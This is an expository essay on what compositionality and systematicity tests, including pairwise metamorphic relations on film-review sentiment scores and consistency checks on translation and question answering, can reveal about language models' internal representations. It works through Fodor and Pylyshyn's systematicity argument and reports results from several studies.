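# What compositionality and systematicity tests can show about the inner workings of language models

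## The question and the ideas behind it

Compositionality and systematicity tests check whether a language model's answers to related inputs are consistent. A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from large amounts of text instead of following hand-written rules. A typical test gives the model inputs that share parts. For example, a model that correctly interprets "John loves Mary" should also correctly interpret "Mary loves John", which has the same words and grammar. Software testers like such checks because they can produce millions of them without knowing the right answers. The interest of cognitive scientists and philosophers is older and comes from a 1980s dispute about what kind of inner machinery a mind must have. However, testers observe only the model's answers, and it is unclear how much those can reveal about its machinery.

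The phrase "internal consistency" has caused confusion about what these tests show. In *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022) use it for what their tests measure, but most of those tests compare a model's outputs with each other. In one, they add the same sentence to two film reviews and check that a model which rated the first review as more positive than the second still does so. In another, which they call a test of "internal" transitivity, they check that a model which labels A a synonym of B, and B a synonym of C, also labels A a synonym of C. Only their experiment on natural language inference (NLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another) examines an intermediate stage of the computation.

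"Output consistency" is a safer name than "internal consistency" for agreement among a model's answers to related inputs. Testers use "internally consistent" much as a lawyer does for testimony whose parts agree with one another, whether or not they are true, and that use is defensible. But a reader from neuroscience may well take the phrase to mean that the model's internal states are orderly, which is a far larger claim.

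A system is systematic if its ability to handle one expression comes with the ability to handle others that have the same parts. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is a property of a model's outputs, from representational systematicity, which is a property of the internal states from which the model computes those outputs. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between performance and competence. They argue that many researchers present their benchmarks as a response to the 1980s dispute, which was about representations, but then measure behaviour.

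### Compositionality

The usual explanation of systematicity is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends entirely on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Philosophers often credit the principle to the logician Gottlob Frege. In the history given in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), Frege never stated it outright. His former student Rudolf Carnap did, named it after him, and meant it only for artificial languages. Around 1970, Richard Montague applied the same mathematics to ordinary English.

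Montague's version is algebraic. Let m be the function that assigns each expression its meaning. The language is compositional if, for every grammatical rule that combines expressions, there is an operation F on meanings such that

m(a combined with b) = F(m(a), m(b)).

Mathematicians call such an m a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. Combining the words and then taking the meaning of the result gives the same result as taking the meanings of the words and then combining those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives an example in which a is "Caesar" and b is "conquered Gaul". The meaning of a is the man, and the meaning of b is the set of people who conquered Gaul. F gives true if the man is in the set and false if he is not, so "Caesar conquered Gaul" is true and "Cicero conquered Gaul" is false. On this simple account, a name means the person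 who bears it, so "Tully", another name for Cicero, has the same meaning as "Cicero". Since F operates on meanings and not on words, "Tully conquered Gaul" must also be false.

Compositionality is linked to systematicity because someone who knows the meanings of "John", "loves" and "Mary", and the operations that go with English word order, can work out both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" without learning anything more for the second sentence.

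The principle rules out little on its own. It doesn't specify what the parts are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* gives the example of "a lot of", which an analyst may treat as one unit or as several. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional if one is free to replace the grammatical rules. The principle constrains meanings only once somebody has fixed the grammar and the kind of meaning at issue. So a tester who finds that a model is "not compositional" has found a conflict with the analysis of the sentences that the tester chose.

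The principle can also be read in two ways, as a claim about a language or as a claim about what goes on in the head of someone who uses it. Russin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences of the form "a is F". One speaker might know twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, one per sentence. The two speakers are indistinguishable on the hundred sentences, and the language is compositional either way.

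Evans thought that evidence could still show whether a speaker uses a rule or a list. In principle, one could examine the speaker's internal states. Otherwise, one could introduce a new name in a single sentence and test whether the speaker understands sentences that combine it with the other nine predicates. A speaker with the rule should understand them immediately, while a speaker with the list would have no basis for understanding them. Modern tests of generalisation closely follow this method. Examining internal states was hardly practical with human speakers in Evans's day, but it is an option with neural networks because researchers can read every number inside them.

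### The argument of 1988

The dispute behind these tests began with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the movement that sought to model the mind with neural networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that no native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but has no idea how to say that the girl loves John. Someone learning from a phrase book could be in that position, because they can memorise any entry and skip the rest. In general, a native speaker who understands a sentence of the form aRb ("a stands in relation R to b") also understands bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this from sentences to thoughts, and they would bet that it holds for animals too, so that a creature that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose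 the one in which the triangle is larger.

Their next premise is that representations built from parts would explain the observation. Both camps agreed that having a thought means being in a state that represents something. Suppose that the state representing aRb contains representations of a, b and R as parts, and that each part keeps its meaning wherever it occurs. A mind that can form this state already has every part it needs to represent bRa. Symbol systems have such parts, called constituents, so they are systematic by default.

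The qualifier "by default" is needed because, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) concede in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, a symbol system can be designed so that certain symbols appear only in first position. But this restriction makes the system's rule more complicated, and anyone proposing it would have to justify the added complexity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks, by contrast, are not systematic by default. A network might contain one node that stands for aRb and another that stands for bRa. The labels look structured to a human reader, but the network could have the first node without the second. If minds were like that, we would expect many of them to be able to represent aRb but not bRa. A connectionist could reply by making it a policy to include a bRa node in every network that has an aRb node. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and answered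 that anyone who stipulates systematicity must also describe a mechanism that enforces it. The only such mechanism they knew of was a system of structured symbols.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) presents the conclusion as a dilemma. Either a network fails to capture systematicity, or it succeeds by implementing a symbol system. If it succeeds, the symbol system supplies the psychological explanation, and the network is a theory of the hardware.

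Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations and what would explain systematic behaviour, not a prediction that networks would fail tests. They did not object to networks as implementations of symbol systems, so they can hardly have thought that no network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles it perfectly and may even be the most efficient way to store it. But if every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four sentences, an analysis into a, b and R explains why, and the table does not.

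The definition of systematicity changed somewhat when it was adopted in software testing. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that the *ability* to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand others. Manino and colleagues cite them for the idea that a model's *predictions* across related inputs should be intrinsically connected. That idea is reasonable to test, but it is a claim about outputs, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was a premise in an argument about what produces them.

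The argument has had critics from the start. David Chalmers objected in 1993 that it relies on basic features of networks, which a network that implements a symbol system also has, so the same reasoning would imply that such a network could not be systematic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions how far human systematicity, the argument's opening observation, extends, noting that someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" does not obviously understand "within a watch". Paul Smolensky gave the first major connectionist reply. He accepted that symbol systems are systematic almost automatically, while making a network systematic takes ingenuity. He proposed networks that bind a vector for each item to a vector for its role in the sentence (a tensor product representation), which gives them something like constituents without making them conventional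 symbol systems.

People still disagree about whether current models meet this challenge. Russin and colleagues think modern networks have plausibly escaped the first half of the dilemma, since they now reproduce much of the behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that the challenge remains unmet.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is relevant to testing because it infers inner structure from behaviour alone. They observed that people are systematic, argued that structured representations explain this, and added that there seemed to be no other explanation. For a language model, an obvious alternative is that both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" were in its training text, which contains far more sentences than any person ever encounters. If large language models turn out to recombine sentences freely with nothing like compositional processing inside, they are a problem for the argument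 from systematicity itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, because the behaviour would no longer be evidence for a single kind of cause.

### What there is to look at inside a network

A modern language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's output, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can then carry information about "class". Vectors from the intermediate layers are called hidden representations.

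The network finally converts its last vectors into output scores. A model that generates text gives a probability to every possible next token. A model that classifies film reviews might give a single number for how positive a review is. Each score reduces a long vector to one number, so many different hidden representations lead to the same score. This is the simplest reason why agreement among scores is, by itself, weak evidence about how the vectors are organised.

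Researchers have two main ways to look further inside a model, and Millière and Buckner explain both with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model represents the subject as plural, a researcher can collect hidden representations from one layer for many sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden representations. If it accurately predicts the subject's number for sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain that information.

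A network can carry information that plays no part in its output. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the hidden representation, leaving as much else as possible alone, and observing whether the output changes as predicted. If the model starts producing the wrong verb form once information about grammatical number is removed, that is good evidence that it was using the information. Millière and Buckner cite experiments that found this sort of damage to subject–verb agreement. They hold that an internal state counts as a representation of something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses that information.

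A further requirement, taken from philosophy, is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Researchers can test for this when a model picks a plural verb for a singular subject. They can check whether the probe reads "plural" from the hidden representation, then shift the vector towards "singular" and see whether the error goes away.

Representational systematicity requires more than encoding a single feature such as grammatical number. The hidden representations of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have to share parts and mark who loves whom, and the network would have to compute its output from those parts. A probe that detects "John" in both sentences shows only a small part of this.

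### From a test result to a claim about the inside

Between a table of test results and a conclusion about representations there are several steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The tester chooses a set of related inputs and states a condition that the outputs should jointly satisfy. In software testing this condition is a metamorphic relation, and a case that breaks it is a violation.
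2. The tester justifies the condition, from logic, linguistics or the nature of the task. A violation of an unjustified condition may be no fault of the model's.
3. The tester runs the model and counts violations. The count supports a claim about output consistency on those inputs.
4. The tester generalises to inputs that nobody tried, which is a claim of behavioural systematicity. Its strength depends on how far the test inputs differ from the training text, something that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley graded into levels in 1994.
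5. The researcher rules out other routes to the same answers, such as memorised sentences or a superficial cue that happens to match the right answer.
6. The researcher looks in the hidden representations for the parts and roles that a compositional account predicts, usually with probes.
7. The researcher intervenes on those parts and checks that the outputs change as the account predicts, including for combinations that played no role in finding them.

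## How a metamorphic test is built and run

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure that separates a program's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. For a program that squares numbers, a calculator can serve as the oracle. Many other programs have no practical oracle, which testers call the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a person usually then has to check the outputs by hand.

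Metamorphic testing is a way to find faults in a program without an oracle, which is a means of checking whether an output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it with several small programs, including one that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is a set of towns joined by two-way roads, the program might report a shortest route of 34 km from town c to town a. A tester can easily check that the route follows real roads, but checking that no other route is shorter is much harder in a large network. Because the roads run both ways, the shortest route from a to c has the same length, so the tester can swap the two towns, run the program again and compare the lengths. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct length.

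A useless program that reported 7 km for every pair of towns would always pass this check. Chen and colleagues also suggest splitting the reported route at a town along the way and running the program on the two parts, whose lengths should add up to that of the whole route. The program that always reports 7 fails this second check, since 7 + 7 is not 7. A program that always reports 0 passes both, so each relation catches only some faulty programs.

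Language models make the oracle problem worse. People can label a film review as positive or negative, but testers can't pay them to label every input a test may need. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that there may be millions of these, because a model's failures can be rare and can depend on small details of wording. Numerical scores often have no right answer at all. Nobody can say whether "Light, cute and forgettable" deserves 0.55 or 0.60 for positivity, but it is easier to say how its score should compare with another review's.

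### The parts of a metamorphic relation

Manino and colleagues define metamorphic relations for language as follows. The model is a function f that takes a text and returns numbers, such as one probability for each class. The tester freely chooses some source inputs x₁, …, xᵤ, usually from an existing dataset, and makes the follow-up inputs from them with fixed transformations:

xᵢ = Tᵢ(x₁, …, xᵤ) for i = u+1, …, v.

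The tester then runs f on all v inputs and checks an output property P, which is a condition on the v outputs taken together. If P is false, the case is a violation. In the road example, the source input is the pair (c, a), T swaps the towns, and P is the condition that the two lengths are equal.

*Metamorphic testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) describes metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the function a program is meant to compute. Every correct program satisfies them, so a violation proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Relations about mathematics often meet this standard, but relations about language seldom do, because a small change of wording can alter the meaning.

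Metamorphic relations differ in how many source inputs they take and in whether the follow-up input depends on an earlier output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, give one for a program that multiplies matrices: A×B + A×C should equal A×(B+C), which takes two source inputs and one follow-up. They also describe a test of search engines in which the tester searches for some keywords, notices that some results come from, say, British sites, and repeats the search for British sites only. The British pages from the first search should reappear. In this test, as in the one that splits a route in half, the tester needs the first output to write the follow-up input. The definition above excludes such cases because T takes only source inputs. This matters little for language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for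 Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations for language tasks, and all but seven fit a definition that keeps the conditions on inputs and outputs separate.

Manino and colleagues found only three kinds of output property in the earlier work on language that they reviewed. Here, y is the output on the source input and y′ is the output on the follow-up input.

*Equivalence* means that the model picks the same class both times. If yᵢ is the probability of class i, the condition is

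there is a class i such that yᵢ > yⱼ and y′ᵢ > y′ⱼ for every other class j.

A review satisfies this condition if its probability of being positive rises from 0.51 to 0.99, but violates it if that probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

*Similarity* is for outputs that may differ in form, such as two wordings of an answer. The tester picks a measure of similarity s and a threshold θ, and requires

s(y, y′) > θ.

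*Order* is for transformations that should push the output in a known direction. If s is a score computed from a single output, the condition is

s(y) < s(y′).

For example, adding "I am very happy" to a film review should make its score more positive.

The transformations vary more. Testers have swapped neighbouring letters, imitated typing errors, replaced words with synonyms, changed the gender of words to look for bias, shuffled sentences, and added random web addresses. But all the relations that Manino and colleagues reviewed have a single source input, and most test robustness, meaning that the output stays stable when the input changes in a small or irrelevant way. Equivalence is also the most common output property in Cho and colleagues' catalogue.

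Robustness is useful, but it has little to do with systematicity. A model that gave every review the same score would be perfectly robust. A robustness test also compares a sentence only with an altered copy of itself, whereas systematicity concerns how a model's handling of one sentence relates to its handling of another.

### Comparing reviews in pairs

Manino and colleagues therefore propose relations with two source inputs, which they call pairwise systematicity. The tester applies the same transformation to both inputs and checks a condition of the form

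P_src(y₁, y₂) ⇒ P_flw(y₁′, y₂′).

The premise, P_src, describes how the model's outputs on the two source inputs compare. The conclusion, P_flw, describes how its outputs on the two follow-up inputs should then compare. Since the premise comes from the model's own outputs, the tester needs no labels.

Their film-review test has this form. T adds a fixed sentence, s is the model's score for how positive a text is, and the order of the scores must match in both directions:

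s(x₁) > s(x₂) if and only if s(T(x₁)) > s(T(x₂)).

Unlike the single-input order test, this test doesn't require the tester to know whether the added sentence is positive. The sentence may raise or lower both scores, as long as the review that scored higher before still scores higher.

One of their examples pairs "Light, cute and forgettable." with "A masterpiece four years in the making." and puts "Thank you." in front of each. The scores in this table are invented to show how the test treats different outcomes.

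| What happens | "Light, cute…" before and after | "A masterpiece…" before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise, order stays | 0.62, 0.74 | 0.95, 0.97 | Relation holds |
| A near-tie reverses | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.95 | Violation |
| A wide gap reverses | 0.62, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.40 | Violation |
| The order is wrong both times | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.20, 0.25 | Relation holds |

In the first row, the scores rise by different amounts, which is allowed. The second and third rows count equally, although a change of 0.02 is a much smaller fault than a large drop from a good score. The model passes the last row even though it twice rates a forgettable film far above a masterpiece.

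### The sentiment experiment

Manino and colleagues ran this test on a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to classify texts as positive or negative. They used 10,605 film reviews from a dataset that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). These "reviews" are excerpts, mostly single sentences, from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected them in 2005, and each is labelled with the writer's overall opinion of the film.

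Pairing every review with every review, in both orders, gives 10,605 × 10,605 = 112,466,025 pairs. Manino and colleagues repeated the test with six added sentences and found these shares of violations:

| Added sentence | Position | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| My friends were happy, though. | End | 10.0% |
| Anyway, the sound of the rain outside was soothing. | End | 9.0% |
| As always: popcorn and coke make everything better! | End | 7.8% |
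| Thank you. | Start | 6.8% |
| I watched this movie with my brother. | Start | 5.7% |
| Here is my review: | Start | 4.5% |

They conclude that the model is fairly systematic. For comparison, if an added sentence completely scrambled the ranking of the reviews, about half the pairs would reverse. The test in effect measures rank correlation, which is how well two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, a standard measure of this, Kendall's τ, equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs, so the results correspond to values between 0.80 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

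The three sentences with the most violations all went at the end of the review, and the three with the fewest all went at the start. Either position or wording may matter more. Separating their effects would require testing each sentence in both places.

The 112 million pairs are also much weaker evidence than 112 million independent tests would be. Half of them are the other half with the two reviews swapped. More importantly, they all reuse the same scores. The model runs once on each original review and once on each of its six altered versions, so 74,235 runs yield about 675 million test cases. If one review falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom when the tester adds a sentence, that change reverses its order with all 10,604 others.

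Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points for the 10% figure, which understates the uncertainty. The uncertainty depends on the number of reviews, and a better way to estimate it is to resample whole reviews and recompute the share of violations each time. For a conclusion about added sentences in general, the sample size is six. Manino and colleagues count the quadratic growth in test cases as an advantage of their method. This growth helps a tester find particular pairs that the model ranks inconsistently, but it adds far less to the strength of the overall result.

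The model was probably trained on many of the reviews in the consistency test, along with their labels. Its model card, Hugging Face's *SiEBERT*, lists Pang and Lee's collection among the 15 datasets on which the developers fine-tuned and evaluated it. They held out part of each dataset for evaluation and trained the model on the rest. The model classified 91.0% of the held-out excerpts from Pang and Lee's collection correctly. The consistency results still describe how consistent the model's outputs are on these reviews, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar text, since the added sentence may be the only new part of a follow-up input.

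Manino and colleagues also counted violations for each review separately, and the model had misclassified reviews at both ends of the range. The review with the highest rate, "This isn't a 'Friday' worth waiting for.", took part in violations in 26.9% of its pairs, and the model had classified it as positive. The model also classified as positive a review that calls a comedy a "wretched work" that "falls flat". That review had a rate of 0.000, so it kept its place relative to practically every other review whichever sentence the tester added. Another review with a rate of 0.000 calls the director "surprisingly brilliant", and the model classified it as negative.

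The model misclassified all four reviews shown in the paper, two from each end. So a model can be consistent about a review and still be wrong about it. The paper recommends using metamorphic tests alongside ordinary tests with labels, because the two reveal different faults.

Misclassified reviews turn up at both ends, possibly because a two-class model gives most reviews scores close to 0 or 1, while many of its mistakes score somewhere in between. Few other reviews have scores near these, so a misclassified review's score can change a little without causing any violations. But if an added sentence moves the score close to 0 or 1, the review overtakes thousands of others at once. The paper doesn't include the individual scores that would settle this, and four reviews out of 10,605 are too few to show how often inconsistency and error go together.

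### What the test constrains inside the network

Although the tester only compares scores, one can work out what the test requires of the vectors behind them. In the last step, the classifier computes its score from a vector z. For two classes, the order of the scores is the order of the quantity

w·z + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights, w·z is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The weights pick out one direction in the space of vectors, and the score depends only on how far along that direction z lies. Manino and colleagues read their test in these terms. Adding a sentence moves every review to a new point, and the test requires the points to keep their order along the direction w:

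w·z₁ > w·z₂ if and only if w·z₁′ > w·z₂′.

Suppose a network's last vectors have only two entries and w is (1, 0), so only the first entry counts. One review starts at (3, 5) and another at (1, −2), and the added sentence moves them to (2, −40) and (0.5, 7). The first entries fall from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0.5, so the relation holds, even though the second entries change much more. The vectors in this version of RoBERTa have 1,024 entries, and the test constrains only one direction, not the 1,023 at right angles to it. If the network does store the parts of a sentence in an orderly way, that order may lie entirely in the directions the test doesn't constrain.

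Along the one direction that counts, the requirement is strict. If there are no violations at all, there must be an increasing function h such that

s(T(x)) = h(s(x))

for every review x in the test. In other words, the effect of the added sentence may depend on how positive the review was to begin with, but on nothing else about it. Very different mechanisms can satisfy this, including one that merely adds up a fixed number of points for each word.

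Other output properties constrain the vectors differently. Suppose the premise is that the model puts both reviews in the same class. With two classes, this means their vectors lie on the same side of a flat boundary. The test then requires the two new vectors to share a side as well, but they can be anywhere on either side. A tester with access to the vectors could instead require that two vectors that start close together stay close. This would constrain every direction, but only for pairs that start close together.

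In each case, the tester sets the constraint by choosing the relation. Manino and colleagues contrast this with regularities that arise on their own in training, such as the geometric relationships between the vectors of related words. Other researchers have explained those relationships by the contexts in which the words occur.

### Prompted models and free text

The fine-tuned RoBERTa always returns numbers for the same two classes. With today's large language models, people write a prompt that describes the task, add the text to work on, and get text back. The input therefore has two parts, and a tester has to decide which to transform. Cho and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change only the text so that they can compare the outputs. Changing the prompt would instead test the model's sensitivity to instructions.

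*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) presents a testing tool and gives an example of such a test. The prompt tells the model to answer a question using only the information given, and to write "unknown" if it can't. The information is that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question is what geological features glaciers form. The transformation inserts random spaces, and the output property is equivalence. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces, which violates that property.

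Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct, because the passage describes where glaciers form and doesn't mention anything formed by them. Someone who knows that glaciers carve out cirques might defend the other answer. The tester doesn't have to decide which answer is right, since extra spaces shouldn't change the model's answer.

"Unknown" and "cirque" are easy to tell apart. But if the model had answered "unknown" the first time and "The passage does not say" the second, a letter-by-letter comparison would report a false violation, because the two answers mean the same thing. The tester therefore needs to estimate whether two texts have the same meaning. Cho and colleagues use a second, smaller language model to turn each answer into a vector. Their tool then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right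 angles. By default, the tool treats two answers as equivalent if the similarity is above 0.8, as different if it is below 0.4, and as neither if it is in between.

Unlike ordinary sameness, equivalence in this sense is not transitive. Suppose that answers A and B have a similarity of just over 0.8, and so do B and C. The angle between the vectors in each pair is a little under 37 degrees. The angle between A and C can be almost twice as large, which gives a similarity of about 0.28. The tool would then treat A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but A and C as different.

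The second model also makes mistakes. It can give a low similarity score to two ways of saying that the answer is unknown, and it may well give a high one to two sentences that differ only by a "not". Terragni remarks that the similarity score in effect becomes part of the oracle. A reported violation may therefore come from a fault in the comparison rather than in the model under test.

Large language models can also give different answers to the same input on different runs, so an output property may fail even when the tester changes nothing. When Cho and colleagues re-ran their failing cases, only 28% failed in all ten runs, though 62% failed in more than half of the runs. Barr and colleagues describe an older remedy, statistical metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks statistically whether the relation holds between varying outputs. This requires running the model more times for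 each test case.

Cho and colleagues include the pairwise test of film reviews in their catalogue, but it is not among the 36 relations they ran. A tester could run it by prompting a model to write a score between 0 and 1 for each review. Models often write round numbers, so many scores would probably tie, and the tester would need a rule for ties. For example, Cho and colleagues' tool treats scores within 0.1 of each other as equal when it checks equivalence.

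The geometric reading would no longer apply directly either. A model that writes "0.8" produces it token by token, so its last layer need not have a single direction that orders the reviews by their written scores. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead ask it whether each review is positive or negative and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If each word is a single token, the comparison again depends on one direction in the last layer, and the test constrains the order of the reviews along that direction.

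## How testers decide what a consistent model should do

Violating an expected relation between sentences counts against a model only if that relation holds in the language. For example, replacing a noun with the name of a broader class does not always keep a sentence true. "This is a red car" implies "This is a red vehicle", but "This is a small elephant" does not imply "This is a small animal", because "small" means small for the kind of thing the noun names. A model that accepts the first inference and rejects the second is right both times, but a tester who assumed that the replacement always preserves truth would record a violation.

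*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses this contrast in one of its tasks for language models. The task involves three kinds of inference. From "red car", one can infer the noun alone ("car"), a broader noun ("vehicle"), and the broader noun with the adjective kept ("red vehicle"). The third inference fails for "small elephant", because a small elephant is not a small animal. Some adjectives block even the first, since an alleged thief may not be a thief. Compounds also have exceptions. A trenchcoat is a kind of coat, but "turncoat" means a person who changes sides.

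Spelling and word order don't distinguish these cases, so a program that generates follow-up inputs needs information about how each word behaves. Dhar and colleagues use datasets labeled with the right answers, while a metamorphic tester has no such labels but still has to know when the relation should hold.

Testers can avoid this problem by using only colour adjectives, but then they never test "small" or "alleged". They can also require a weaker relation between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that a relation that is too weak misses important failures, while one that is too strong raises false alarms. It also warns that when language models propose the relations, some will sound plausible but be logically invalid.

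### Fixing the grammar and the meanings

Compositionality doesn't determine which inferences to expect. A semanticist can give "small" a compositional meaning that takes the noun's meaning as input and picks out whatever is small for that kind. "Red" can have a simpler meaning, and phrases with either adjective are compositional.

Peter Pagin and Dag Westerståhl, in a survey article also called *Compositionality*, show how little the principle demands until somebody has fixed the grammar and the meanings. One of their formulations concerns substitution. Let s[u] be an expression that contains u, and s[t] the same expression with t in place of u. If both are meaningful, then

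if u and t have the same meaning, s[u] and s[t] have the same meaning.

Compositionality requires that replacing an expression with a synonym never change the meaning of the whole. A language would meet this condition if all its expressions had the same meaning, because no substitution could change anything, or if no two did, because there would be no synonyms to substitute. Pagin and Westerståhl still deny that compositionality is trivial, since a particular assignment of meanings can violate it. In *Questions about Compositionality*, Westerståhl reports views ranging from "trivial or empty" to false for natural languages.

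When a tester swaps "film" for "movie" and expects the same answer, the prediction comes mostly from the tester's decision that the two words mean the same thing. That decision depends on the kind of meaning at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Frege's observation that "Cicero is identical to Cicero" is trivial, while "Cicero is identical to Tully" can be informative, although both names refer to the same man. A tester can swap the names in "Cicero was an orator" and expect the truth value to stay the same, but the swap could change the truth value of "Anna believes that Cicero was an orator", because Anna may never have heard the name "Tully".

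*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) takes its equivalent expressions from the model being tested. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, paraphrase questions or translate them into other languages, and then compared its answers to both versions. In their illustration, the model answers "Marrakesh" to an English question about Morocco's capital and "Marrakesch" to its own German translation. The answers are consistent, though both are wrong, since the capital is Rabat. Elsewhere GPT-3.5 often gave conflicting answers, even about simple facts. Because the model wrote the second version of each question itself, these conflicts can't be explained by a difference between the tester's idea of a synonym and the model's. The model may still have translated badly, however, and Ohmer and colleagues ran further checks for that.

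### When a translation should stay the same

Even with the word meanings fixed, testers have to choose how far the meaning of a phrase may depend on its context or internal structure. Under local compositionality, the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. Global compositionality also allows the internal structure of those parts to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares "Book thieves steal" with "Biblioklepts steal". If "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean the same, local compositionality requires the two sentences to mean the same. Global compositionality doesn't, because "book thieves" has parts that "biblioklepts" lacks.

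In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) examine the conflict between local and global compositionality in machine translation, and they count information from elsewhere in the sentence as global too. They use arithmetic to illustrate the local kind, since (3 + 5) is 8 wherever it occurs. In language, the meaning of a part often depends on the rest of the sentence. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", a translator needs the word "bananas" to know that "dates" means the fruit.

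"The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language" tested models trained to translate English into Dutch, using between one million and 69 million sentence pairs. One test joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. Another replaced a noun and allowed only one word of the translation to change, apart from the Dutch article, which depends on the noun. The models often failed both tests. Those trained on more data were more consistent, which counts somewhat against the idea that compositionality lets a learner manage with few examples.

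Idioms require the opposite behaviour. A word-for-word Dutch version of "raining cats and dogs" is nonsense, so the translator has to treat the phrase as a whole. Dankers and colleagues followed 20 idioms through training. At first the models mostly produced common Dutch words, then translated the idioms literally, and later began to learn the idiomatic translations. When ten random words surrounded an idiom, even the fully trained models translated nearly all of them literally. The same models that were not local enough in the first tests were too local with idioms. A tester who always expected either behaviour would penalise some correct translations.

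Dankers and colleagues then read 900 pairs of inconsistent translations to see what had gone wrong. Among the pairs from the tests that recombine sentence parts, they classified the changes as follows:

| What changed between the two translations | Share |
|---|---|
| One translation contained an error | 40% |
| The wording changed, with both equally good or bad | 38% |
| The source was ambiguous and the model read it in two ways | 16% |
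| Only the formatting changed, mostly punctuation | 6% |

Sixty percent of the inconsistencies were rewordings rather than mistranslations, but rewordings can still cause problems. The difference between a rewording and an error can be small. For example, one translation may render "the single largest" as "the largest" and another as "the only largest". Dankers and colleagues also looked for something in the altered context that might have prompted the rewording, and found nothing. In one case, changing "doughnut" to "donut" occasionally led to a translation in which the king eats a donkey. Unprompted rewording is a fault for users who need predictable translations, but it is poor evidence that the model misunderstood the sentence.

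### How many violations are faults

Cho and colleagues ran the largest check of this kind on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language, and catalogued 191 relations from them. They implemented 36 of these and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, judging sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related.

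On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 did best, with 14%. The relation mattered far more than the model, since the rates for individual relations ran from 0% to 80%. In the relation with the 80% rate, the tester swaps two entities in a one-way relationship, and the model should then name the opposite relationship. The swap resembles the step from "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John". Cho and colleagues list this relation among their more effective ones, with many failures and few false alarms. But they also suspect that the high rates on this task come partly from how they compare answers, because several answers can be right. Asked about the relationship between Charles I and Charles II, a model might answer "son" one time and "successor" another.

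The three researchers divided a sample of violations among themselves and judged each one by hand to find out how many were genuine. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. About 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation. For example, one meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a human reader might not understand either. Replacing "great" with "superb" should not change the answer to a question about a film's plot, but it can legitimately raise a sentiment score.

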